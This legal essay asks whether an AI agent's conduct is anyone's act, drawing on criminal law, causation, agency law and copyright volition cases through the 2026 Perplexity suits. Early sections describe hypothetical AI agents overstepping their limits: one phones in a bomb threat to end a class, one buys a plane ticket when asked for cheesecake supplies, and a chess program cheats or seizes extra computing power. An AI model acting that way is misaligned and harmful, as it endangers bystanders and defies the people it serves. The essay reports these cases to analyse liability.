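# When an AI system's conduct counts as an act, and whose act it is

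## What the law means by an act, and why machines make it hard to say whose

In law, an act is conduct that carries legal consequences for someone. Running a red light is an act, but a tree falling on a parked car is not, and the car's owner bears the loss unless somebody had a duty to cut the tree down. What a machine does is harder to classify. For decades courts have had to decide whether a server's copy of a photograph, a computer's letter to a taxpayer or a car's speed under cruise control was anyone's act, and if so whether it was the owner's, the user's or the programmer's. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take several steps toward a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a phone line.

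Suppose a student types "help me cope with this boring class" into an AI agent, and the agent phones in a bomb threat because emptying the building would end the class. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed this example in 2024 as a warning. Desai and Riedl (2026) retell it with some skepticism in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, because they think existing software engineering already limits much of what an agent can do wrong. If it did happen, a teacher could break a wrist during the evacuation even though nobody had asked for a threat.

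A court could treat the call as the student's own act, performed with a tool. It could treat the call more like an employee's conduct and attribute it to a principal, the person or company the agent was working for. It could treat the call as the machine's own act. Or it could conclude that the call was nobody's act, an event like the falling tree, and leave the teacher to pay the hospital bill.

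The idea that a machine can itself be a wrongdoer has had little success. Air Canada came close to arguing it after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. A court can also end up concluding that nobody acted, which few people would defend, when every rule that might hold a person responsible requires something missing from the facts. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

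### Three meanings of "volition"

Judges deciding whether something was an act often use the word "volition", but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

Criminal lawyers use the word "act" in roughly its everyday sense, for a willed movement of the body. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal statutes, defines an act as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary". But it permits a conviction only where the person's conduct includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. A failure without any accompanying action counts only if the definition of the offense covers it or some other law imposed a duty to act. The code defines "voluntary" by listing what falls outside it: reflexes and convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that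 does not come from the actor's effort or determination, whether conscious or habitual. Australia's federal criminal code similarly treats conduct as voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will, according to *4.2 Voluntariness*, a guide for practitioners from the Attorney-General's Department.

This requirement is easy to meet, and the word "includes" makes it easier. The student was awake and typed the sentence deliberately, and on the Code's wording one willed movement can be enough. A prosecutor would struggle to prove the student's state of mind, which the Code treats separately and divides into four levels. A person brings about a result purposely if it is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is practically certain that it will follow. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligent if she should have been aware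 of such a risk. In both cases, her conduct must also fall grossly short of the proper standard. The student neither wanted nor expected a bomb threat, which leaves recklessness and negligence. Both depend heavily on what an ordinary user knows about how AI agents behave. The Code does not cover the agent itself, because the agent has no body to move and the Code's definition of "person" extends to corporations and unincorporated associations but not to software.

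In American copyright law, volition has much less to do with the will. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a company that ran servers for Usenet, an old network of discussion boards. Users had posted a publisher's photographs there, and the servers automatically copied and passed on posts. Giganews deliberately operated this system and charged for it, but the court found no volitional conduct. The judges wrote that volition in this setting "does not really mean an 'act of willing or choosing'". It means causation, so the defendant's conduct must be reasonably describable as the direct cause of the infringement. This reading explains how a company can do everything on purpose and still lack volition, though not every judge accepts that volition and causation are the same thing. The essay *Minds, Machines, and the Law* argues that a copying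 machine could itself be "functionally volitional".

A third meaning of "act" depends on whether anyone made a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. On its natural reading, the letter offered to settle the taxpayer's whole debt, including interest, for $839,115.43. The taxpayer paid. The tax office later maintained that it had never agreed to forgive the interest, and two of the three judges sided with it, with Justice Kerr dissenting. The majority held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion, and that nobody had gone through that process here. Contract law raises a related difficulty, because offer and acceptance seem to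 require that someone meant to offer and someone meant to accept, yet two programs can trade without anyone meaning to do either at the time.

The result for the tax letter depends on which meaning one applies. The officer's keystrokes were willed movements, so a criminal lawyer would find a voluntary act. By his own evidence, he also caused the letter to go out, which would largely satisfy a copyright judge. But he made no decision. A finding in one area of law that somebody did or did not act "volitionally" is therefore a poor guide in another.

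### Liability and causation

Once there is a wrongful act, whoever did it may be directly liable, and anyone who induced it, contributed to it, or controlled and profited from it may be secondarily liable. The US Supreme Court made contributory liability for copyright infringement much narrower on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, where music companies had sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy. The Court limited this liability to defendants who intend their service to be used for infringement, either by actively inducing it or by selling a service tailored to it. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a note from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, also describes a concurrence in which Justice Sotomayor argued for keeping other routes to secondary liability open.

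Secondary liability is liability for someone else's wrong, so a secondary claim fails if nobody is directly liable. In *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, the copyright lawyer Robert Clarida (2025) worries that defendants may soon argue that an AI system chose the works, copied them and sent them out, which would leave infringement without any direct infringer.

Clarida sorts torts, civil wrongs such as battery or negligence, into three levels by how much fault the claimant must prove. A subway passenger who topples onto a neighbor when the car lurches commits no battery, because he did not intend the contact. A grocer who leaves a spill on the floor is liable for carelessness, whatever he intended. Someone who works with dynamite or keeps a wild animal is liable for the harm however careful he was. This last standard, called strict liability, also applies to copyright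 infringement, but the claimant must still show that the defendant caused the harm.

Causation in turn has two parts. A but-for cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened, and most harms have many. A proximate cause is one that a court judges close enough to the harm to carry liability. Lawyers have never reduced this to a formula, and Clarida, who favors the concept, concedes that it amounts to a policy judgment about who ought to pay. A harm can have more than one proximate cause. In a 1994 New York case, a passenger urged a driver to follow a drunk motorist, the pursuit turned into a high-speed chase, and the motorist died. The court let the claim against the passenger proceed although he had not been driving.

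A later act can also break the link, and lawyers then call it an intervening cause. In Clarida's example, a 1908 Arkansas case, a mining company left blasting caps beside a track that schoolchildren used, and a ten-year-old took some home. His mother, who wrongly thought they were spent, let him play with them for a week and then take them to school, where one injured a friend. A jury found the company liable, but the state supreme court reversed because the parents' conduct had come between the company's carelessness and the injury. An intervening cause has to be independent of what came before, and courts look closely at whether the first actor could have foreseen it.

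With an AI agent in the mother's place, the student, or the company that built the agent, set things going, and the agent then did something that neither had in mind. If that breaks the chain of causation, the teacher with the broken wrist has nobody left to sue, because the agent, unlike the mother, is not a person. A 2025 California statute rules out the crudest version of this argument. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability on the facts, so defendants can probably still make much of the same argument in other terms.

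### Why software is not a legal agent

The option of attributing the bomb threat to a principal comes from agency law, where "agent" has a narrower meaning than in engineering. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard summary of the American rules, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent then owes her duties of loyalty and care, and gains the power to change her legal position, for instance by signing a contract that she must honor.

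The extent of that power depends on his authority, which a principal rarely spells out. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the postal service would have charged $75. He likely had implied authority to do so, since he could reasonably believe, given the hurry, that his boss would approve. Under apparent authority, a principal whose own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is authorized cannot then disown that person. Employers also answer for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, but not for those committed on a "frolic", a detour for the employee's own purposes.

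Software fits almost none of this. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a legal person, one that can hold rights and owe duties, can be a principal or an agent. Companies and governments qualify. Maritime law even holds ships liable in some instances, so a legal person need not be anything like a human, and a legislature could presumably extend personhood to software. That might not help much, because *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so the single principal that agency law presupposes is missing. It also notes that the threat of liability does not deter software.

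DeMott instead classes a computer program with the typewriter and the fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that the employee was off on a frolic, but a malfunctioning instrument gives its user no such defense. For DeMott, that holds even if neither designer nor user anticipated the malfunction. In that respect, the tool theory exposes users to more liability than the employee analogy would. It settles only the consequences in agency law, such as who is party to a contract, and would not by itself make the student guilty of a crime. DeMott was also writing about programs that deal with others within limits a programmer set in advance, which differ from AI agents.

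### From fixed rules to AI agents

Software that runs on fixed rules, such as tax-preparation software, can surprise its owner, but only within limits. Desai and Riedl point out that its possible responses are finite, though perhaps too many to test in full. When something goes wrong, an engineer can analyze the program and find the error.

A generative model, which produces text or images in answer to a prompt, is unpredictable in its exact output. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of the image generator DALL-E. Nobody can foresee the exact picture it will produce, but it will predictably answer a prompt with a picture, and a person then looks at the picture and decides what to do next.

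With an AI agent, the action itself becomes hard to foresee. The user sets the goal, and the system chooses how to reach it and then does it, for example by sending an email or paying a bill. Three distinct features matter for the law.

- Initiation is starting a task unasked. A company leaves an agent in charge of its supply chain; weeks later a shipping lane becomes dangerous, and the agent reroutes a cargo that no one had mentioned to it.
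- Chaining is taking many steps that follow from one another. Asked to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, an agent picks a flight, the flight fixes the dates, the dates determine which hotels have rooms, and so on down to the payment. The user approves none of these steps singly, and a mistake in the flight carries through to everything after it.
- Goal pursuit is choosing the means to an end. In an example that Desai and Riedl take from OpenAI researchers, a user tells an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan.

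Older machines could also initiate some actions. A thermostat turns on the heating without being asked, and a 2000 federal statute on electronic signatures defined an "electronic agent" to include a program that initiates an action without human review. The student's bomb threat doesn't involve initiation by the machine, because the student asked for something.

Goal pursuit is the feature that makes an AI system least like a typewriter. When a typewriter prints the wrong letter, it has malfunctioned, and everyone can agree on what it should have printed. Desai and Riedl describe a chess program whose only goal is to win. If it can perceive and move only the pieces, it will try to win by the rules. If it can act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent, make an illegal move or take extra computing power. Its programmer wanted none of that, but the program would be doing what the programmer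 specified, and an engineer looking for a fault might not find one.

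## Automatic copying: who makes the copy when a machine makes it

A server cannot pass on a message or show a photograph without copying it, if only for a moment, and liability for copyright infringement is strict. When the public began to use online services in the 1990s, judges therefore had to decide whether a computer's owner counts as the maker of every copy it produces.

### From Netcom to the record button

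The word "volition" entered copyright law through *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A former minister of the Church of Scientology had posted works by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a Usenet newsgroup. He used a computer bulletin board that connected to the internet through Netcom, an access provider. The bulletin board's computer and Netcom's computers made temporary copies of his posts as they passed them along. Two earlier courts had held bulletin board operators directly liable for what their users posted. Judge Whyte, of a federal district court in California, declined to follow them. He accepted that liability was strict, but wrote that "there should still be some element of volition or causation". He found none where a customer merely uses someone else's system to make a copy.

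His reasons were largely practical, as Denicola (2016) recounts in *Volition and Copyright Infringement*. If Netcom had infringed, so had every other server that relayed the posts, and Whyte did not want to "hold the entire Internet liable for activities that cannot reasonably be deterred". He let the claim of contributory liability against the two operators go forward, because it was unclear what they had known about the infringement. He rejected the claim of vicarious liability, which requires control over the infringer and a direct profit from the infringement, because there was no such profit.

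A working group set up by the Clinton administration did not share his concern. It had recommended holding service providers liable, arguing that they could stop infringement more easily than copyright owners could. In 1998 Congress took a middle course. It created "safe harbors" that limit the remedies against providers who meet certain conditions, and it left the courts to develop Netcom's rule.

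In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), the Fourth Circuit applied the rule to a company that reviewed what its customers posted. LoopNet ran a website for commercial property listings, and some subscribers uploaded photographs that belonged to CoStar. A LoopNet employee checked each photograph and clicked a button to put it on the site. The majority still found no direct infringement, because the statute required "conduct by a person who causes in some meaningful way an infringement". In its view, the subscriber had begun the process. The majority also gave LoopNet some credit for the checking, which Clarida notes had reduced the number of infringing photographs.

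One judge dissented, complaining that the majority had taken the defense "well beyond Netcom" and given online businesses far more protection than print publishers get, as quoted by Copyhype, a blog on copyright law. He had a point, because a bookstore that innocently sells an infringing book is liable for selling it, whether or not the author began the process.

The best-known version of the rule comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Cablevision*. Cablevision, a cable company, wanted to let customers record programs without a recorder at home. It would split its programming into two streams and send one to viewers as usual. The other would pass through temporary buffers while a server checked whether any customer had asked to record the program. If someone had, the server would save the program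 to a part of a hard disk reserved for that customer. To the customer, it would feel like using an ordinary recorder, with a remote control and a record button.

Film and television companies sued before the service began. They alleged only direct infringement, and Cablevision gave up the defense of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The case over the recordings therefore depended on who would make them. The trial judge, Denny Chin, thought Cablevision would, because it owned and maintained the equipment, decided which channels customers could record and had a continuing relationship with them.

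The Second Circuit reversed. Judge John Walker wrote that with an ordinary video recorder, "the person who actually presses the button" supplies the volition, not whoever built or owns the machine. He saw no reason to treat a recorder at the far end of a cable differently, and compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. Walker distinguished this from asking an employee to make the copy, because the employee chooses to operate the machine, while an automatic system carries out commands automatically. According to *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court used this distinction to deal with earlier rulings against copy shops that sold photocopied course packs to students, where an employee had pressed the button.

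Walker conceded that choosing the channels brought Cablevision closer to the copying than a copy shop would be, but not close enough for Cablevision to count as making the copies. He also left open whether someone could contribute so much to a copy that they should be directly liable even though another person made it.

The buffers raised a separate problem, because Cablevision's computers would copy every program into them whether or not a customer requested it. Both sides agreed that this was Cablevision's own doing. The company escaped liability because no buffer held more than 1.2 seconds of programming at a time, which the court considered too brief to count as a copy under the statute. So even in the case that produced the button test, something a machine did without a request was its operator's act.

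### Why Aereo performed although its subscribers pressed the button

Aereo sold live broadcast television over the internet. The majority opinion in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) describes how the system worked. A subscriber picked a program on Aereo's website. A server then assigned that subscriber one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse and tuned it to the broadcast. The system saved the program in a folder reserved for the subscriber and streamed it from there, a few seconds behind the live signal. Even when two people watched the same program, each had a separate antenna and copy.

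The broadcasters said that Aereo was publicly performing their programs. Aereo answered that it only supplied equipment, and that if anyone was performing the programs, it was the subscribers. Two lower courts refused to halt the service, but the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three.

Justice Breyer's reasoning for the majority depends on a piece of legislative history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had considered companies that put antennas on hills and ran cables from them to people's homes. It held that these companies did not perform the programs they carried, because they were more like viewers, who do not perform, than like broadcasters, who do. Congress disliked the result and rewrote the statute in 1976. To perform a television program now means to show its images or make its sounds audible, so the network performs it, the cable company performs it, and so does a person who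 turns on a set at home. (Someone watching at home does not infringe, because the copyright owner controls only public performances.)

This largely defeated Aereo's argument, because if several people can perform the same program at once, proving that the subscriber performed it does not prove that Aereo did not. Breyer then found that Aereo, like the cable companies, used its own equipment to pick up broadcasts and carry them to paying customers. The one difference was that a cable system transmitted all the time, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until someone clicked. Breyer did not think this mattered, because cable subscribers had also chosen what to watch, by turning a knob, and the difference was "invisible to subscriber and broadcaster alike".

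Justice Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He would have applied what he called a "simple but profoundly important rule", that only volitional conduct can make a defendant directly liable. He thought this usually depends on who selects the copyrighted material. Aereo's subscribers selected it, so he compared the company to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card". He dismissed the majority's approach as guilt by resemblance.

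The ruling's reach beyond television is disputed. The majority did not mention volition, and it allowed that in cases about other technologies the user's part in operating the equipment and choosing the content "may well bear on" the answer. A 2026 post on the law blog internetcases, *When the machine gets you in trouble*, draws from the ruling the broader principle that a company can be responsible, even though a user pressed the button, if it built its whole system to deliver the result that the law restricts. Aereo had done so, whereas Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a general-purpose server.

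The principle is hard to find in Breyer's opinion, attractive though it is. The opinion relies on Aereo's similarity to cable television and on what Congress did about cable. The principle is also hard to reconcile with *Cablevision*, since a system for recording television is built to copy television.

### Copies that nobody asked for

The button test helps little when a system makes a copy that no user requested. MP3tunes ran an online music storage service. Whenever a customer uploaded a song, the service's software also fetched a picture of the copyrighted album cover from Amazon.com. A jury found MP3tunes directly liable for copying the covers, and in 2016 the Second Circuit let that finding stand. Judge Walker later quoted the reason in the same court's *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019): the system had "retrieved a copyrighted item that a user did not request", often without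 the user's knowledge, so the company had directed the copying.

The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2007 over the thumbnail pictures in Google's image search. Google's software collected and shrank the pictures automatically, and no employee looked at any of them. The court treated the thumbnails as prima facie infringement by Google itself, although it thought fair use would probably excuse them.

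MP3tunes and Google had set up software to copy whatever fitted a description. In both cases the court treated that as enough to attribute the copying to the company, although nobody there had chosen these particular pictures or pressed a button to copy them. Of all the copyright rulings, these two are the closest to the case of an AI agent that starts a task unasked. An agent pursuing a user's goal is a harder case, because the user has asked for something but not for each step. The judges in *Polyvore* faced a small version of that problem.

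### Volition or causation: Giganews and Polyvore

By the time of *Polyvore*, the federal appeals courts were divided over what "volition" meant. In *Giganews*, the 2017 Usenet case, the Ninth Circuit had equated it with proximate cause. The court also rejected the argument that *Aereo* had abolished the volition requirement by not addressing it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that year. Copyhype calls it odd that lower courts have followed Scalia's dissent more closely than the majority opinion.

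Polyvore was a website for making fashion collages. Its Clipper tool let users copy pictures from any other site into their Polyvore collections. BWP, which licenses photographs of celebrities, found at least 79 of its pictures there and sued. Its lawyers also produced a spreadsheet of 85 other images. Each of these appeared at nine addresses on Polyvore's site, once as the user had clipped it and eight more times in different sizes. The software had apparently made those eight extra copies without the user asking for them.

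The three judges agreed to send the case back for more fact-finding but agreed on little else, so each wrote separately. Walker thought that designing the Clipper was not volitional conduct, because the tool worked on any picture, whether or not it was protected. He attributed the copy the user had asked for to the user, but thought a jury could find that Polyvore made the other eight, as MP3tunes had made the copies of album covers in its case.

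Judge Pooler could not see why the number of copies should matter when the machine was "simply a passive agent". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told the court that websites routinely make several sizes of a picture so it displays properly on different devices. If so, Walker's rule would make many ordinary website operators potential infringers because of a technical detail their users never see. The safe harbor might still protect them. Walker wanted the trial court to find out whether the extra copies served only to help users view the pictures, in which case Polyvore might owe nothing.

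Walker and Judge Jon Newman also argued about whether volition and causation are the same thing. Walker said they are different, using a dictionary definition of volition as the act of making a choice. Proximate cause comes from negligence law, where courts ask which risks a careless person should have foreseen, and he thought it did not belong in a tort for which carelessness is irrelevant. He added that proximate cause does not appear in the Copyright Act, that it confuses juries, and that courts mostly use it to find defendants not liable.

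Newman replied that infringement is a tort and that nobody is liable for a tort they did not cause. He argued that judges who wrote about volition were really explaining causation, and that it would help to call it that. Walker's own *Cablevision* opinion supports this reading, since it refers to "the volitional conduct that causes the copy to be made". Newman also worried that trial judges had misread the opinion to mean that only a person operating the controls could count as making the copy.

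The choice of word matters because a harm can have several causes. Newman relied on general tort rules that can make a person liable for substantially assisting a wrongdoer, or for letting someone use his equipment when he knows they will do wrong with it. He thought a court might find that Polyvore knew its users would clip celebrity photographs, many of them protected. Unlike a copy shop, Polyvore also had a continuing relationship with its customers. Newman did not decide the point, but on his approach the user and the company could both have made the same copy.

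Newman's argument seems stronger, partly because of how Walker applied his own definition. Polyvore chose to run software that would resize whatever came in, but it did not choose to copy any particular photograph of Ryan Gosling nine times. It had similarly chosen to offer the Clipper, and Walker held that this choice was not enough. The eight extra copies differ from the first because no user had asked for them, which helps show who caused the copies but tells us little about whether Polyvore made a choice.

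### Giving the order: ABKCO v. Sagan

Three years later another panel of the same court applied the button test to a man who had given orders to an employee. William Sagan owned a company that in 2002 bought the archive of the concert promoter Bill Graham, including recordings of the Rolling Stones, the Who and the Grateful Dead. The seller told him he would need permission from the record companies and artists to exploit the recordings. From 2006 his companies sold them as downloads and streams, and in 2015 a group of music publishers sued over 197 songs.

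The trial court held Sagan personally liable along with the companies. In *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Sagan* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the finding of infringement for the songs in the concert videos, at least 146 of the 197, but reversed the judgment against Sagan himself. His chief technology officer had testified that Sagan told him which concerts to make available, and that Sagan had planned the digitizing of the tapes with a public website in mind. The court dismissed this as "only instructions and plans". There was no evidence that Sagan had pressed the button, and the court contrasted him with two executives in an earlier case who had uploaded songs themselves.

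The publishers might well have won on vicarious liability, but they had pleaded only direct liability. A company officer who can supervise an infringement and has a direct financial interest in it may be vicariously liable, and IP Update's *When Are Compulsory Copyright Licenses Compulsory?* reports that nobody disputed Sagan's power to supervise or his financial interest. According to the law journal commentary *Not Wolfgang's Fault* (Fordham IPLJ, 2023), the trial judge had in effect applied the vicarious standard under the wrong name. In October 2023, the Supreme Court declined to take the publishers' case.

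Their best argument had been a conflict with the First Circuit. In 2012 that court held an archbishop directly liable for religious texts that a colleague had posted to the archbishop's website at the archbishop's instruction. The archbishop had not done the copying himself either. The First Circuit did not decide whether copyright law requires volitional conduct, but said that if it does, the archbishop's conduct was enough.

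### Where the two readings part

*Cablevision* comes out the same way under the button test and proximate cause, though proximate cause requires more analysis. Under the button test, the viewer makes the recording, and no further analysis is needed. Under proximate cause, both Cablevision and the viewer start out as but-for causes of the recording. Clarida then treats the viewer as an intervening cause, because the viewer acts independently of the company, at a different time and place, and decides for herself what to record. Her choice therefore breaks the chain of causation that began when Cablevision built the system.

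Under the New York jury instruction that Clarida himself quotes, a later act excuses the earlier actor if a reasonable person would not have foreseen it. But Cablevision foresaw that its customers would press "record", because it had built the system for that purpose. A jury that took the instruction literally could find that the company and the viewer had made the copy together. Newman also agreed with the result in *Cablevision*, but for a different reason. In 1984 the Supreme Court had protected the maker of home video recorders, and he did not think it should matter whether the recording sits on top of the television or on a distant server. His reason is sensible, but it has more to do with whether people should be allowed to record television than with who caused the copy.

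The readings lead to different results for Sagan. Under the button test, the technology officer made the copies, not Sagan. But the officer was following orders, so he was not independent of Sagan in the way that a viewer is independent of a cable company, and his conduct could not have surprised Sagan, who had asked for it. Nothing broke the causal chain, and Clarida concludes that Sagan was at least jointly liable. Scalia's version of the doctrine supports the same conclusion, because Sagan selected the concerts.

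*ABKCO*'s version of the doctrine is therefore narrower than the one its most prominent defender had in mind. It is also hard to reconcile with *LoopNet*, where a company employee pressed a button and the court still found no direct infringement.

Under the button test, a court looks only at the last person to act. On the proximate-cause reading, it also considers that person's relationship to everyone further up the chain. When an independent customer acts last, the operator usually does not count as the copier under either approach. When a subordinate acts last, the boss is ruled out as the copier only under the button test. If software acts last, a court applying the button test may find that nobody made the copy, whereas a court looking for a proximate cause can continue up the chain until it reaches a person or a company.

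Clarida offers some evidence that ordinary people reason in the second way. In a 2008 study, respondents read about a university department that let staff, but not professors, take pens from a bowl. A staff member and a professor each took one, and nobody could then write down an important phone message. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but most respondents blamed the professor, who had broken the rule. In follow-up studies they did so even when the staff member had taken the last pen. This fits the intuition that Sagan was responsible. It is weaker support for a legal test, because in a copyright case the court often has to decide whether the defendant broke the rule.

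### A rule for sorting claims

Denicola, writing before *Polyvore* and *ABKCO*, thought that "volition" and "proximate cause" were both the wrong labels. Netcom chose to run its servers, so it acted with volition in any normal sense. Lawyers ordinarily use proximate cause to connect a wrong to the victim's injury, but the judges in these cases wanted to connect the defendant to the wrong. He argued that they were really looking for a link between the defendant and the particular work.

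He did not think selecting the work was the only possible link. Professors choose what goes into a course pack, but the copy shop that prints it is liable. Human involvement isn't essential either. If Netflix streamed films without a license, it would surely infringe, even though its subscribers pick the films and its computers do everything else. Denicola proposed asking instead whether the operator could have prevented the infringement without policing its customers. Netcom could not have, but an unlicensed Netflix could leave the film out of its catalogue.

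This explains more of the cases than the button test does. Sagan, for example, had no customers to police and only needed to leave a concert off his list. The answer is less certain for Polyvore, which could, without monitoring anyone, have stopped making extra sizes of every picture, but could not have identified BWP's pictures.

The main defense of the doctrine is that it separates direct from secondary liability. If everyone who contributed to a copy counted as having made it, the law would not need separate rules for people who induce infringement or profit from it. Scalia wrote in *Aereo* that the purpose was not to excuse defendants but "to channel the claims against them into the correct analytical track", and Walker repeated this in *Polyvore*. On this view, a company that escapes direct liability still has to answer a secondary claim, where what it knew, controlled and earned will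 matter.

The Second Circuit cases partly support this. The television companies in *Cablevision* and the publishers in *ABKCO* had not brought secondary claims, and BWP had abandoned its own. Some of what looks like a failure of the doctrine may therefore result from how the plaintiffs' lawyers framed their cases.

A musician named White made beats for an album by an artist called Rivers, under a spoken agreement that gave him half the royalties and a promise of live bookings. When the bookings stopped, he took the album down from DistroKid, a service that sends musicians' recordings to platforms such as Spotify. Rivers uploaded it again, and White sued DistroKid in New York. The court dismissed his secondary claims in 2024. In February 2025 it also rejected his direct claim, as Eric Goldman's blog reports in *"Volitional Conduct" Doctrine Helps DistroKid Defeat Copyright Infringement Claim*.

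White had pointed out that DistroKid copied, reformatted and distributed the album. The judge answered that all of this happened automatically on Rivers's command, and that she had chosen the platforms. The extra copies made along the way did not change that, and supposing that anyone at DistroKid had been involved would be "pure speculation".

The result seems fair, since DistroKid had no way to check the terms of a spoken agreement between two musicians, but the reasoning is more doubtful. The judge repeatedly cited the absence of human involvement. Newman had warned against this misreading of *Cablevision*, which would have cleared MP3tunes too. A better ground for the decision is that Rivers asked for the album to go to those platforms, and the copying was how it got there.

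The sorting defense also depends on secondary liability being effective. Copyhype argued in June 2026 that it is now much less so, because *Cox v. Sony* had sharply narrowed contributory liability three months earlier. If courts limited direct liability on the understanding that secondary liability would cover the rest, they should reconsider that limit. Copyhype would drop the button test, apply proximate cause, and let more than one party be directly liable for the same copy, including those who design and run automated systems. It expects that carriers like Netcom would remain safe, and the statutory safe harbors would still apply. *Cox* did not narrow vicarious liability, which the publishers did not claim against Sagan, but that claim fails where the defendant did not profit directly from the infringement, as in *Netcom*.

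## Generative AI output: the prompt as the button

Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine. A user types a question, and the software searches the web, selects pages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Several publishers have sued Perplexity, saying the answers often repeat their articles word for word. Perplexity replies that even if this is true, the user, not the company, made the copies by typing the prompt.

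### The motions and the publishers' answer

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in September 2025. The *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity copies their content when it collects web pages, when it feeds them to the model and when it delivers the answer. On November 3 Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the claim about the answers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025), Perplexity argued mainly that the claim relied on "atypical usage" and that a user who extracts copyrighted text supplies the volition.

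The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025, and Perplexity filed similar motions to dismiss on February 27, 2026. The newspapers amended their complaints instead of responding, so Perplexity filed new motions on April 17, three weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies mainly on *Cablevision*, the 2008 ruling that customers, not the cable company, made the recordings on a remote video recorder. "Users press the button, and Perplexity's answer engine automatically executes," its lawyers wrote. In August they made the same argument against CNN before the same judge, Loretta Preska.

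Perplexity has not asked Judge Preska to dismiss the claim that it copied articles to build and run its search index. It disputes that claim too, but accepts that the claim concerns its own acts. The newspapers could therefore lose every claim about the answers and still go to trial, where the main issue would probably be fair use.

The publishers want the court to look at the whole system. Britannica argued that collecting the text and generating the answers are parts of one integrated process, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025). MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the newspapers told Judge Preska in May 2026 that Perplexity itself had "scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their articles for use in its answers.

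No ruling on any of these motions had been found by early December 2026. Perplexity's August brief against CNN cites none, although a decision in the newspapers' cases would have been difficult to omit.

Other judges in New York have let claims about AI output go forward without settling who makes the copy. Judge Sidney Stein did so in October 2025 in a suit over ChatGPT, as Smith reports in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*, but Perplexity points out that he was not asked to rule on the volition argument. The next month another judge refused to dismiss publishers' claims against Cohere, which sells a similar product. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains that Cohere had challenged the direct infringement claim only as it applied to summaries of articles. Judge Preska may not settle the matter either. On a motion to dismiss, she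 has to take the publishers' factual allegations as true, so a ruling for them would mean only that their claim might succeed.

### How far the comparison with Cablevision goes

The comparison works best for the prompts in the newspapers' complaints. Whoever wrote them asked for "the first five paragraphs" of an article or for "exact passages", or told Perplexity's programming interface to "provide the contents" of a particular article. Perplexity suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers wrote them. Someone who types such a request has chosen a work and asked for a copy of it, much as a Cablevision subscriber chose a program and pressed "record" on a remote control, and the request seems to count for just as much.

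Most people presumably use an answer engine differently. One of Perplexity's own examples is "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" Someone who asks this wants a number and does not know which pages the software will fetch. If the answer includes a paragraph from the Times, her question was a but-for cause of the copy, but she did not choose the article or ask for its wording.

Perplexity accepts that a system's owner can be directly liable for copies that no user requested, and it cites the case of MP3tunes, whose software fetched album covers when customers uploaded songs. A paragraph copied into the answer to a factual question looks much like one of those album covers, because in both cases the software copied something the customer hadn't asked for. Perplexity's defense is therefore stronger for the test prompts than for ordinary customers' questions.

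The publishers have so far alleged little about ordinary customers. By Perplexity's count, the two newspapers describe infringing answers for only eleven registered works, although the Tribune alone lists 3,245 registrations and the Times claims that Perplexity infringed millions of works. The newspapers ask the court to infer that other users get similar results. Perplexity's records of customers' questions would presumably help show whether they do, but the newspapers can expect to see those records only if the claim survives.

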